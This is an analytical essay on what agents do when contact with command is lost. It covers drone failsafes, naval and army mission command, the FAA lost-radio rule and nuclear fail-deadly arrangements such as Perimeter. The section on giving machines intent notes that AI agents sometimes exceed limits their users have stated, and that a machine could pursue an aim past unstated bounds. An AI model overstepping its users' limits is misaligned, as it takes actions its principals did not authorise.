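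Some faults leave an aircraft without a working fallback. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* warns that the failsafe will not detect autopilot hardware failures, such as a restart in mid-air, or tell whether the plane's software is working correctly. PX4 has a safeguard that sends a drone home while it still has enough battery to get there, but it may never trigger if nobody has entered the battery's capacity, and the drone gives no warning. Operators therefore need to check before each flight that a fallback is active, as well as test that it works.

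### When stopping does harm

Aircraft cannot simply stop. A ground vehicle running ArduPilot can be set to hold its position, according to ArduPilot's *Failsafes*, but a fixed-wing drone that holds must keep moving and will eventually run out of power. Ground vehicles can also cause problems when many stop at once, as when a stalled fleet of robotaxis blocks the streets. A train that stops in a tunnel because its radio has failed is safe unless there is a fire on board.

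Designers handle this problem with a series of fallbacks, each needing less information than the one before. In PX4, an autonomous drone that loses track of its position first tries to return, which requires a position on the map and a recorded home. If it lacks either, it tries to land, which requires only an estimate of its movement relative to its surroundings. If that is missing too, it descends without knowing where it will come down. Later fallbacks carry more risk, and a jammer that blocks both radio and satellite navigation can quickly force a drone towards the last one.

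A drone also needs a safe place to go, and that place may change during the flight. One Fire Scout returning to the frigate USS *Simpson* could not lock on to the ship's landing system, according to NAVAIR's *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*. After several attempts, operators moved it a safe distance from the ship and brought it down in the sea, and the crew later recovered it. They could choose the spot because they still had contact. A cut-off drone would have needed instructions for this before take-off, and its recorded home position might by then have been open water. For weapons, the less harmful state can mean simply attacking no new targets, which a Pentagon clause on lost communications requires of some systems.

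Timers can reduce unnecessary returns, since many silences are short. Breaking Defense (2011) reported that Rear Admiral William Shannon, in a dispute over the Fire Scout helicopter's reliability, rejected a standard that counted a five-hour mission as incomplete after a five-minute loss of the data link. If the helicopter can circle safely for that long, a longer timer saves the mission at little risk. Five minutes would be far too long for a drone flying on its last stick position.

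Defenders also say that a published fallback lets others plan around a silent agent. In *UAS Contingency Management*, Fern, Rorie and Shively tested how the choice of fallback affected twelve retired air traffic controllers managing simulated traffic near Los Angeles that included one drone. When the drone lost its link, it turned for home after one minute, turned for home after eight minutes, or continued along its planned route. None of these differed significantly from a normal flight in safety, efficiency or workload. However, the drone's operator contacted the controllers after each failure, and a study this small can miss moderate effects. The result suggests that controllers can cope with any of these defaults if they know which one the drone will follow, but it does not show that returning is safer than continuing.

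Several layers of protection are safer than one only if they don't fail for the same reason. PX4 lets operators set two geofences, which are virtual boundaries around the flight area. A drone can hold at the inner one and end its flight only if it crosses the outer one. But both depend on the same estimate of position, so a wrong estimate can make both fail. Human checks can also fail together. In 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six hydrogen bombs for 36 hours after crews mistakenly loaded them onto a plane. *Nuclear Command and Control* lists five checks that should have caught the mistake. If each had independently missed one error in ten, all five would have missed only one in 100,000. Instead, people at each stage relied on the others and skipped their own checks.

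Staged fallbacks do least to answer the objection that a default protecting one agent from acting alone can force its partner to do so. Suppose two drones must attack together, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing its link and turning back. Both will arrive 81 per cent of the time and neither 1 per cent of the time, but 18 per cent of the time one will arrive alone. That drone could turn back too if it learned of the failure, but the one that lost its link may have no way to tell it.

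A commitment point reduces this risk. A drone that loses its link before the point turns back, and one that loses it after the point continues. If the chance of losing the link is the same throughout the flight and the point is halfway, the chance that exactly one drone turns back falls from 18 to about 10 per cent. But nobody can call off a drone whose link fails after the point. The bombers' turn-back point worked similarly, because a crew that had received a valid order and then lost its radio would continue to its target.

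## The case for carrying on with the known aim

Two drones that must attack together usually do better if each carries on after losing its link. Suppose, as before, that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing contact, and that there is also a 5 per cent chance that headquarters cancels the attack while they are in the air. If a drone that loses contact turns back, its partner arrives alone about 17 per cent of the time. If it carries on, both arrive whenever the attack is still on, but about 1 per cent of the time at least one drone carries out an attack that headquarters has cancelled. Turning back is the better rule only if carrying out a cancelled attack does at least eighteen times as much harm as an attack by one drone alone.

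Armies that practise mission command think most of war resembles this example. Orders go astray, and by the time a reply comes back the enemy has moved. Silence is therefore normal, and a commander should prepare for it before the battle by making sure his subordinates understand what he is trying to achieve. A unit that loses contact can then work out what he would want now, which may differ from his last order.

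### Nelson's rule for captains who could not see the signals

In October 1805 Vice-Admiral Horatio Nelson was waiting off Cadiz for the French and Spanish fleet to come out. In his secret memorandum of 9 October, printed in *Letters and Dispatches of Horatio Nelson*, he wrote that he expected to command forty ships, and that forming them into a single line in shifting winds and thick weather would take so long that he would lose the chance of a decisive battle. He decided that the fleet would sail in the order in which it would fight, in two lines of sixteen with a fast squadron of eight. Once Vice-Admiral Cuthbert Collingwood, his second in command, knew Nelson's intentions, he would have the "entire direction" of his own line. The British would cut through the enemy's line and overpower its centre and rear before the ships at the front could turn back to help.

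The memorandum also covers the loss of signals, which gun smoke made likely. Captains were to use their own line as a rallying point. If a captain could not see or understand the signals, Nelson wrote, he could not do "very wrong" by placing his ship alongside an enemy's.

This default worked partly because a captain could go alongside the nearest enemy without knowing what the rest of the fleet was doing. A poor choice of opponent also did little harm. If two British ships chose the same enemy, they beat it sooner. A ship that fought alone still had a good chance because British crews generally fired faster than French or Spanish ones, but the same rule could have ruined a fleet with worse gunners.

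Nelson also tried to keep silences short and limit misunderstandings. He told Henry Blackwood, the frigate captain watching Cadiz, that he never wished to go more than forty-eight hours without hearing from him. He sent Collingwood the plan with a letter saying it was meant to put him "perfectly at ease respecting my intentions" and leave him free to use his judgement. According to *Nelson's Letters and Dispatches*, Captain George Hope of the *Defence* wrote on his copy that the attack off Cape Trafalgar on 21 October followed these instructions, with 27 British ships against 33 enemy ships. The British captured or destroyed eighteen enemy ships and lost none, although Nelson was killed. Historians still argue about how closely the approach matched the plan, and a victory by better-trained crews is only modest evidence for the rule.

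### Jutland and Grouchy

At the Battle of Jutland on 31 May 1916, the Royal Navy's admirals lost touch with one another even though they had radio as well as flags. Vice-Admiral David Beatty's battlecruisers were scouting ahead of the main fleet, and four fast, powerful battleships under Rear-Admiral Hugh Evan-Thomas followed a few miles away. When scouts reported the enemy, Beatty turned and signalled the new course by flag, but smoke and distance hid the flags from Evan-Thomas. He could see the battlecruisers turning, but he held his old course for several minutes because he had no order to follow them, and his battleships missed the opening of the fight.

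That night the German fleet crossed behind the British on its way home. Officers in some of the rearmost British battleships saw large German ships but did not tell the commander-in-chief, Sir John Jellicoe. He kept steaming south and lost the chance to fight again in the morning.

Evan-Thomas later said he had taken the silence to mean that Beatty had another course in mind for him, perhaps to catch the Germans between the two forces. Andrew Gordon, in *The Rules of the Game* (1996), traces this passivity to a Victorian navy that had trained its officers to rely on elaborate signals. Other historians blame Beatty, whose staff were slow to repeat the order by searchlight and who had not explained his methods to Evan-Thomas, although the battleships had joined him more than a week earlier.

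Napoleon beat the Prussians at Ligny on 16 June 1815 and the next day sent Marshal Emmanuel de Grouchy after them with about 33,000 men, partly to find out whether they meant to join the Duke of Wellington's army. Late in the morning of 18 June, Grouchy heard heavy gunfire from the direction of Waterloo. One of his generals, Étienne Gérard, urged him to march towards it, but Grouchy refused because his order was to follow the Prussians. He spent the afternoon attacking one Prussian corps at Wavre while troops from the other three went to Waterloo and helped Wellington win the battle.

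Historians dispute how much Grouchy could have changed. The roads were deep in mud, a river lay in his way, and he might have arrived too late. A dispatch that Napoleon's staff sent that morning still directed him towards Wavre. But if the purpose of his march was to keep the Prussians away from Napoleon, the order no longer served that purpose by midday. An agent that follows its last order may therefore act differently from one that pursues the aim behind it.

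### Orders that state the purpose

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, wanted officers to follow the purpose of their orders. In his 1869 *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders*, he told them to order no more than absolutely necessary and to avoid planning beyond what they could foresee. An officer who lost touch with his superior had a duty to restore communication, but Moltke thought it absurd for him to wait for orders when none could come.

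The German infantry regulations of 1906 went further. They obliged a subordinate to change an order, or not to carry it out, if events had overtaken it. He had to report what he had done and bear full responsibility for it. The 1910 edition of Moltke's *Instructions* distinguished between ranks. Leaders of smaller units were to march towards the sound of the guns, while senior commanders were first to consider how doing so would affect the whole campaign. Grouchy commanded two army corps, so even this rule would not have settled his argument with Gérard.

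*The Art of Command*, published in translation by the newsletter Tactical Notebook, describes a regimental commander who sends a battalion to occupy Cherry Hill in order to cover the regiment's left flank. If the regiment then moves on, the major commanding the battalion must either stay and leave the flank uncovered or disobey his order. If he had been ordered simply to protect the flank, he could have followed the regiment without new instructions.

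*Mission Command* (2019), the current U.S. Army doctrine, defines commander's intent as a clear, concise statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. The statement should let subordinates achieve the commander's aim without further orders, even when the operation does not go as planned. The commander writes it personally, keeps it to a brief paragraph and delivers it face to face if possible. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. Commander's intent is one of seven principles of mission command. The others are competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, mission orders (which state the result to achieve but not the method), disciplined initiative and risk acceptance.

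Under disciplined initiative, a subordinate keeps to the plan until he realises that it no longer suits the situation. Before he departs from it, he considers whether the benefit outweighs the risk to coordination across the wider operation, and whether his action will further his superior's intent. He tries to report first if there is time, but must act without permission if he cannot reach his commander. If he is unsure whether to call or to seize a passing opportunity, he should act, provided that he can do so within the intent. The manual prescribes tighter control for operations in which several units must coordinate closely, such as a helicopter assault.

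The manual also has an everyday rule that silence counts as approval. Where possible, subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses. This saves time, but silence may also mean that the report or the refusal was lost.

Other armies have given subordinates less latitude. The Regimental Rogue's *Advice to a Young Officer* (1917) treats changing an order as disobedience, even when the change would give a better result. A noncommissioned officer may fill in details that his commander left open. If an order fails to arrive and someone has to act, he must decide for himself what to do and then report it. Under these rules, a subordinate may use his own judgement when an order is missing but not when it is outdated.

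The US manual cites the American airborne landing in Sicily in July 1943 as an example of initiative. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy forces they found, cut communication lines and blocked roads, and the most exaggerated German reports put their strength at ten times the true figure. Like Nelson's captains, the groups could do useful work alone. But the army chose this success for its own manual, and a single case doesn't show how often scattered units fail.

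### Doctrine and practice in the German army

Historians disagree about where the German practice later called *Auftragstaktik* (roughly, "mission tactics") came from and how often officers followed it. The US manual traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena. *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article published by the Australian Army, draws on Stephan Leistenschneider's 2001 study and rejects a direct link to those reforms. It dates the practice to 1858, when Prince William, the Prussian regent, ordered generals to stop their officers from interfering too early in subordinates' work. Opponents known as "normal-tacticians" feared that independent units would fail to mass their troops and fire, and they wanted binding, uniform procedures. The 1888 regulations rejected their position, but the argument continued into the next century.

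The article also reports Marco Sigg's 2014 study of what German officers did between the wars of unification and 1945. Sigg found less independence in smaller units than the doctrine's reputation suggests. He studied three divisions in the Second World War and attributed this to better communications and to commanders who led from the front. Senior officers used their freedom more, and some abused it by pursuing their own plans while claiming to follow their orders "to destroy the enemy". German military culture encouraged this because it treated doing nothing as a worse mistake than doing the wrong thing.

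An article in Task & Purpose argues that mission command in the German army of 1914 to 1918 was a fiction except at the lowest levels. It may have worked for platoon and company commanders, but higher command kept shifting between micromanagement and delegation.

The 1914 campaign also shows how initiative can split an army. In early September the German supreme command told General Alexander von Kluck to keep his First Army behind its neighbour and guard the flank towards Paris. He pushed on across the Marne to pursue the retreating enemy, and French troops from the Paris area attacked his exposed flank. When he turned to face them, a gap opened between the two German armies, and the German right wing had to retreat. Kluck had acted on the general aim of defeating the enemy, but he could not see how his advance would affect the other armies.

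### Carrying on by a public rule

An agent needs much less trust and judgement to carry on safely if everyone concerned knows what it will do. The US regulation 14 CFR 91.185, which the FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure* quotes in full, sets a known default for pilots whose radio fails under instrument flight rules. These rules let pilots fly in cloud while air traffic controllers keep them apart.

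A pilot who loses radio contact in clear weather continues by sight and lands as soon as practicable. Landing soon matters because controllers may have to reroute or delay other aircraft to protect a silent one, according to the FAA's *Two-way Radio Communications Failure* (2015). But the pilot does not have to land at an unsuitable airport or only minutes short of the destination.

In cloud, the pilot follows the route the controller last cleared him to fly. If the controller was using headings to steer him towards a point or route, he flies straight there so that he doesn't follow a temporary heading indefinitely. If he has no assigned route, he takes the one the controller told him to expect, and failing that, the one in his flight plan.

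After losing radio contact, a pilot flies each stretch at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the minimum for that stretch, and the one the controller told him to expect. In an example from the 2015 edition, a controller has assigned a pilot 6,000 feet and told him to expect 8,000 feet at point B. His radio fails between A and B.

| Stretch | Last assigned (feet) | Minimum (feet) | Expected (feet) | Pilot flies at (feet) |
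|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 6,000 | 5,000 | not yet in force | 6,000 |
| B to C | 6,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| C to D | 6,000 | 11,000 | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| D to E | 6,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The rule also sets when the pilot descends. If his clearance ends at a point where an approach to the airport begins, he starts his descent as close as possible to the time the controller told him to expect further clearance. If the controller gave no such time, he uses the arrival time calculated from his flight plan. In that case, a pilot who took off at 10:00 and filed a two-hour flight starts his descent at about 12:00, and waits if he reaches the point early.

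The controller has the same clearance and flight plan, so he can work out where the silent aircraft will go. An older FAA order for controllers bases control in such cases on "anticipated pilot actions". Neither side needs confirmation, because both knew the rule before take-off. Similarly, the two generals would not have needed the messenger if they had fixed the attack in advance and nothing could change it.

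Controllers also allow for error. The FAA's *Emergencies* tells them to restrict or suspend other instrument traffic that the missing aircraft could affect, unless they can separate aircraft by radar. This restriction applies for 30 minutes after a set time, such as the missing aircraft's latest estimated arrival. A pilot can report a radio failure by setting his transponder to code 7600. If he can still hear, the controller may ask him to answer questions by making turns. After five minutes without contact, the controller must treat the flight as suspicious and report it, so others consider a hijacking while he plans for a pilot who follows the rules.

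The FAA acknowledges that it is "virtually impossible" to write rules for every radio failure. It expects pilots to use their judgement in cases the regulation does not cover, and lets them depart from it in an emergency. In *The problem with lost com procedures*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, airline pilot Chip Wright describes a larger gap in the regulation. In April 2025 the radar and radios serving Newark airport failed while he was flying there from Houston. His dispatcher told him to divert, then to continue, then to divert again. Wright argues that the rule assumes one silent aircraft, but a failure on the ground can cut off dozens, several of which may be planned to reach the same point at the same time. Controllers also seldom let anyone fly the whole filed route, and the rule doesn't specify how long a silence must last before it counts as a failure.

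### Whether machines can be given intent

Mission command needs far more preparation than the radio rule. The US manual says that trust grows through shared experience, with few shortcuts, and that subordinates should learn to act within the commander's intent before communications break down. Many subordinates may not get that practice. An article in War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, says that a lack of trust and an aversion to risk hinder mission command on army bases in peacetime.

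The US Army expects to need these skills. *How the Army Fights*, a guide released on 7 October 2026, warns that the Army's communications rely too much on vulnerable space links, according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026). The guide calls for hardened ground networks and for AI that processes sensor data and shortens the time between finding a target and firing. But it also says that ground combat units take years of rigorous training to build, as Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) reports. According to UA.News' *US Army issues new guide to modern warfare*, which summarises a Defense News report, the guide also rules out replacing soldiers' judgement with autonomous networks.

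War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) is more hopeful. It imagines an infantry company in 2028 in which algorithms assess the terrain and propose places to engage the enemy, and platoon leaders refine the proposals and give the orders. The article describes this as mission command by "human and machine judgment". The army would have to teach leaders how AI systems reach their recommendations, and record leaders' decisions so that the algorithms can adapt to context. The machines would advise officers who know the commander's intent, and no one would rely on a machine to interpret it on its own.

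A stronger case for machines would start from the fact that the intent is a short text. Software can store it exactly, and identical copies of one program would all interpret it from the same starting point, whereas human units need years to reach a shared understanding. But the text leaves out a lot. Nelson did not have to tell his captains to spare a neutral merchant ship or to stop firing at an enemy that had surrendered. A machine without this background could pursue the stated aim past limits that a human subordinate would take for granted. AI agents sometimes exceed even the limits their users have stated.

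Explanations may help with this problem while a person is present. In a thesis listed on Air University's *Mission Command* page, Catt proposes an AI system that subordinates can question about how it reached a conclusion. Subordinates could then use their own expertise to check that a recommendation fits the senior commander's intent before taking lethal action. A platoon that has lost contact with headquarters could still question a system it carries, but nobody could question a drone that has lost its link.

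More information from above can also make people worse at acting without it. In a 2025 thesis, Major Salvatore Corrado explains how the volume of data from advanced command systems can weaken disciplined initiative and erode trust between levels of command. Sigg similarly found that in German divisions, better communications went with less independence in small units. If an army uses reliable links to direct every move, its subordinates may have had little practice acting on their own when the links fail.

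Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by giving machines a public rule, as in drone swarms whose members all use the same method to divide up tasks. Each machine can then predict the others without interpreting anyone's intent. But like the pilot's rule, this works only in situations the designers foresaw, and a machine may have no judgement to fall back on in other situations.

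## The case for retaliating when command goes silent

Nuclear planners who favour retaliation want an enemy to know in advance that silencing the leadership will not prevent it. If a country can fire its missiles only on its leaders' orders, an enemy can disarm the whole force by killing them or cutting their communications. Strategists call this decapitation, and the chance of achieving it invites a first strike. A plan to retaliate without an order removes that incentive, and if it deters the enemy, nobody has to carry it out. Such a design is called fail-deadly because losing command triggers or permits retaliation.

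A threat of retaliation can deter an attack without being certain. Suppose an attacker would gain 1 from a strike that went unanswered and lose 99 from one that drew retaliation. If the alternative is peace, worth 0, he should hold back whenever the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent. But if he already expects war and puts the average result of waiting at a loss of 50, he should strike unless the chance of retaliation is above 51 per cent. A doubtful threat may therefore keep the peace for decades and then be too weak to prevent an attack in a crisis.

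Experts disagreed about how easily the Soviet Union could have decapitated the United States. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer in Montana, thought a few dozen well-aimed warheads could do it. His *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) describes the airborne command post that was supposed to pass on the order if the bases on the ground were gone. Its most reliable radios had a short range, its three-mile trailing antenna tended to jam, and studies predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes. Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, was more confident. His 1987 analysis, summarised in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (Hayes, 2018), counted 2,307 command, communications and warning sites, 143 of them of the highest priority. Carter thought an attack on all of them would take so long that American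 forces would already be on their way. He also expected surviving forces to retaliate under their own direction, so his confidence depended on forces that could act without the president.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver made the always/never dilemma, the demand that nuclear weapons always fire when ordered and never fire without authorization, a central idea in the study of nuclear command. While contact lasts, a force can meet both demands by firing if the order comes and holding if it does not. Once contact fails, a planner has to give priority to one of them.

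Code locks cannot solve the problem, because a lock that only the president's message can open makes the weapon useless once he is dead. If a general is to retaliate alone, he needs the codes beforehand. Feaver and Geers point out that he must also be able to make an order look genuine to everyone below him, so they could not tell an unauthorised order from a proper one. Delegation also weakens civilian control, the third demand they add, because the person given the authority is almost always a soldier.

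### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower's answer was predelegation. He gave a general authorisation in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. Burr (2001) published much of the text of the instructions after a long campaign for declassification, though parts are still secret.

The instructions applied only to certain attacks, including a missile launched at the United States from a submarine, a major assault on large American forces abroad and a nuclear attack on the United States itself. According to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the head of Strategic Air Command could invoke the instructions only if a nuclear attack had "in fact occurred", as confirmed by procedures the president had approved, and it was impossible to reach the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

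A commander who met these conditions then had to make every effort to consult the president, as far as he could without losing his command. If he failed, his options depended on where the attack fell, according to documents released by the National Security Archive. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas, he could use nuclear weapons against the attackers but could not strike the Soviet Union unless the United States was also under attack. If they attacked the United States, Strategic Air Command could order strikes on Soviet territory. Commanders could act against bombers in the upper atmosphere or submarines about to fire without consulting anyone.

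The authority lasted only until someone could reach the president or his successor. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* also tells the commander to warn aircraft crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, which is not possible with missiles.

Eisenhower worried about commanders assuming this authority through "accident or misinformation", and he tightened the drafts himself. He thought passing it down to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out", and he wanted only six or seven top officers to read the instructions. But he left one large gap. Except where they mentioned missiles, the instructions did not distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so a general in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first if Soviet tanks were overwhelming his forces. The argument from decapitation concerns retaliation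 after a nuclear strike, so it does not justify using nuclear weapons first to avoid losing a battle.

President Kennedy neither revoked the instructions nor issued his own. His advisers wanted to end the arrangement, but he was wary of overruling a celebrated general's military judgement. National Security Archive researchers say he "tacitly reaffirmed" the policy, and Blair says he left it in place deliberately. General Thomas Power, who ran Strategic Air Command during the Cuban missile crisis, believed he held the authority. Kennedy and Power, who might have had to act in his place, had therefore never settled in writing whether the old instructions still applied.

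President Johnson approved essentially the same instructions in March 1964 but denied during that year's election campaign that they existed. Feaver and Geers describe a plan called Furtherance, under which the president's death or disappearance could have led to a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked. In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended planning separate responses to the two countries and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons.

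It is unclear when predelegation ended. Feaver and Geers cite a reported 1976 plan to revoke some or all of it. Blair says that it continued under every president up to Reagan, that senior commanders passed the authority down to two-star officers, and that President Clinton withdrew it in about 1993. He bases the 1993 date on conversations with generals and with Clinton's defence secretary, William Perry. However, *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, a 1998 Los Angeles Times article, cites unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed.

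### The letters in British submarines

Britain always keeps at least one of its four nuclear missile submarines at sea. Each new prime minister writes the same letter by hand to all four commanders, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. Each letter stays on board in a safe inside another safe. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

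The historian Peter Hennessy, who covered the system in his books and in a 2008 BBC radio documentary, *The Human Button*, has described the checks a commander would make before opening the safe. He would first listen for naval broadcasts over a set period. If he heard none, he would look for other signs that Britain still existed, reportedly including whether the BBC's Radio 4 was still on the air. The actual list is secret. Checking a civilian station makes sense because a fault in a naval transmitter would not silence it, although a failure of the submarine's own receiver could make both seem silent.

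The letter is thought to contain one of a few instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or put the submarine under an ally's command. The commander therefore carries out a decision that an elected leader has already made, unless the leader has left it to him. The crew can fire the missiles without a code from shore, so the safeguard against a rogue launch is that several of them must act together.

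A hidden submarine also gives its commander time. Submarines can stay at sea for weeks or months, whereas Blair expects the American command network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. The commander can wait a day and listen again, and the delay does little to weaken the deterrent as long as the enemy cannot find the submarine.

James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, told Hennessy that he would have used the weapons if it had become necessary, but that he could never have forgiven himself if he had lived. Every fail-deadly plan raises the same doubt, because the threat is useful before an attack but carrying it out afterwards saves nobody. Keeping the letters secret partly avoids this problem, since an enemy who knows only that the safe holds one of several possible instructions has to allow for retaliation. In the calculation above, a chance of a few per cent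 was enough to deter an attack outside a crisis.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union built its own system for retaliating when command goes silent, Perimeter, which entered service in the mid-1980s. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs the procedure around it. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders suspected an attack, they could send a "preliminary command", which connected the channels through which an order could travel. Because this command launched nothing, they could send it on uncertain evidence.

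The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself if it had confirmation of nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. It could then fire Perimeter's command missiles, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and sent the launch order to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

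Nicholas Thompson's 2009 account in *Wired*, which drew on the former Soviet missile officer Valery Yarynich, also describes a timer. According to the summary in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system would shut down if the links to the General Staff still worked and between 15 minutes and an hour passed without further signs of attack, on the assumption that people who could give orders were alive. Silence alone did not trigger a launch, but if explosions had been detected and the links were dead, authority passed to the duty officers in a bunker.

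Soviet planners had reason to concentrate on getting the order through to surviving forces, because even a small force was enough to retaliate. One document that Podvig cites assumes that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an American attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Perimeter's defenders say it made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader facing an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait instead of choosing within minutes between firing and losing the ability to fire. Two of Thompson's sources, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, say its purpose was to restrain Soviet "hotheads" as much as to deter Americans. Princeton University's *Bruce Blair Memorial Lecture* (2023) describes Perimeter as less of a hair trigger than the American option of launching on warning, because it requires nuclear explosions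 on Russian soil before a launch.

False alarms during the Cold War support this argument. On 28 October 1962 an American radar station reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. A test program simulating such a launch had been running when a satellite came into view. According to Hayes, operators warned Strategic Air Command and waited for the predicted impact, but nothing exploded. In September 1983 Soviet satellites appeared to detect several American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. If his superiors had believed it, the procedure Podvig describes would still have required them to wait for explosions before ordering a launch.

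### Whether people kept the final decision

Blair (1993) brought the system to Western attention in October of that year, writing that it could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. His evidence included a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart and, by his account, watched an exercise of the system. The Independent reported at the time that other specialists thought his theory unlikely but by no means impossible. Some months later, Yarynich replied in the *New York Times* that the system had a human crew as a "safety catch".

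Soviet insiders gave conflicting accounts of whether the Soviet Union built a trigger that could launch its command missiles automatically. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, says that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the missiles without anyone pushing a button. He adds that leaders would switch the system on only in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer interviewed nine months later, says that he and his subordinates designed such a trigger and that his superiors approved it. But he says that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, head of the General Staff, turned it down on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

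A memo from 1985 favours Surikov. In it Oleg Belyakov, the Communist Party official responsible for the arms industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. He probably would not have written this if such a system had been working since 1984. Podvig (2006) published the memo in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* and concluded that the Soviet Union never built the automatic version. The 1984 test could have shown that a command missile can order other missiles to launch, but not what would trigger the command missile itself. The journalist David Hoffman reached much the same conclusion as Podvig in his book *The Dead Hand*. According to The Independent's *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, Soviet leaders considered full automation but dropped it, and the system they introduced in 1985 relied on "relatively junior duty officers".

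It is less certain how much these officers' judgement would have helped. Podvig says outsiders do not know how much freedom they had. Thompson (2009) asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, with the sensors triggered, timers running and a checklist in front of him. "I cannot say if I would push the button," he answered. American launch crews trained with a similar mindset. Blair practised launching hundreds of times and signed a document promising to do it without reservation. An officer with that training will probably stop a launch if he can see that something is wrong, but he has been taught to treat a completed checklist as an order.

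### The submarine B-59

The Soviet submarine B-59 had a nuclear torpedo, a frightened crew, no contact with Moscow and no prepared plan for retaliation. The familiar story that Vasily Arkhipov's refusal prevented a launch on 27 October 1962 rests mainly on the account of Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on board, who described it decades later. He remembered failing batteries, stifling heat and hours of small explosions around the hull. Captain Savitsky ordered the torpedo made ready and shouted that war might already have begun above them. But in Orlov's published version, Savitsky controls his anger and decides to surface after consulting Arkhipov and the political officer. The claim that Arkhipov alone vetoed the launch comes from later retellings.

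Arkhipov said in 1997 that the danger came after the submarine had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannon nearby, and a dazzled captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack and dived. Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer, recalled that Savitsky did order a dive and call for the torpedo, and that Arkhipov, still on the bridge, saw that the Americans were signalling and stopped him. Some other Soviet submariners have doubted that anyone came close to firing.

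The witnesses also disagree about the rules. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, remembered an admiral telling the captains before they sailed that they could use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans holed their hulls. Others said it needed an order from Moscow. These recollections came long afterwards and cannot all be right. But if officers in one flotilla had different understandings of when they could use the same weapon, what B-59 did while out of contact depended heavily on who was aboard. Arkhipov was there because he was chief of staff of the whole group, and the other boats had nobody in that position.

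Washington had told Moscow that its ships would drop small charges as a signal to surface. The Soviet captains later said the message never reached them, so Savitsky had no way of knowing the explosions were a signal.

### What separates a cautious design from a reckless one

These cases differ in four respects that affect the danger.

| Arrangement | Who decides to fire | What is needed besides silence | When it is active | What the adversary is told |
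|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions | A senior commander | An attack of a listed kind | Always | Nothing officially |
| British letters | The prime minister in advance, or the submarine commander | Reportedly, other signs that Britain is gone | On every patrol | That the letters exist, but not what they say |
| Perimeter, in Podvig's account | Someone at a reserve command post | Nuclear explosions and the loss of the General Staff's post | After a preliminary command | Nothing during the Cold War |
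| Automatic trigger, apparently never adopted | Nobody, once it is on | Sensor readings of nuclear explosions | In a crisis | Under the 1985 proposal, that it is on |

Several signs of attack can mislead together when they share a cause. A single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow would produce light, radiation and blast pressure, and might also cut the lines to the General Staff. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* lists a false indication from Perimeter, which many Western writers call Dead Hand, among three main paths to an inadvertent war between Russia and the United States. Adding sensors would not fully solve the problem. Hayes reports Carter's finding that warning sensors normally disagree with one another, and that adding too many could produce more confusion. A person can ask whether one explosion makes sense as an American first strike, which a simple threshold of light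 and pressure would not do. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have assumed that a single detonation was an accident and not retaliated.

Switching the system on only in a crisis greatly shortens the time in which a fault can do harm. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false trigger on any day it is armed. If it is armed constantly for 40 years, the chance of at least one false trigger is about 77 per cent. If leaders arm it for only 20 days in that time, the chance is about 0.2 per cent. In a crisis, though, forces are moving, new software is running and people are short of sleep. If these conditions make false triggers ten times as likely, the chance rises to about 2 per cent, which is still far below 77 per cent but too high for an event of this kind.

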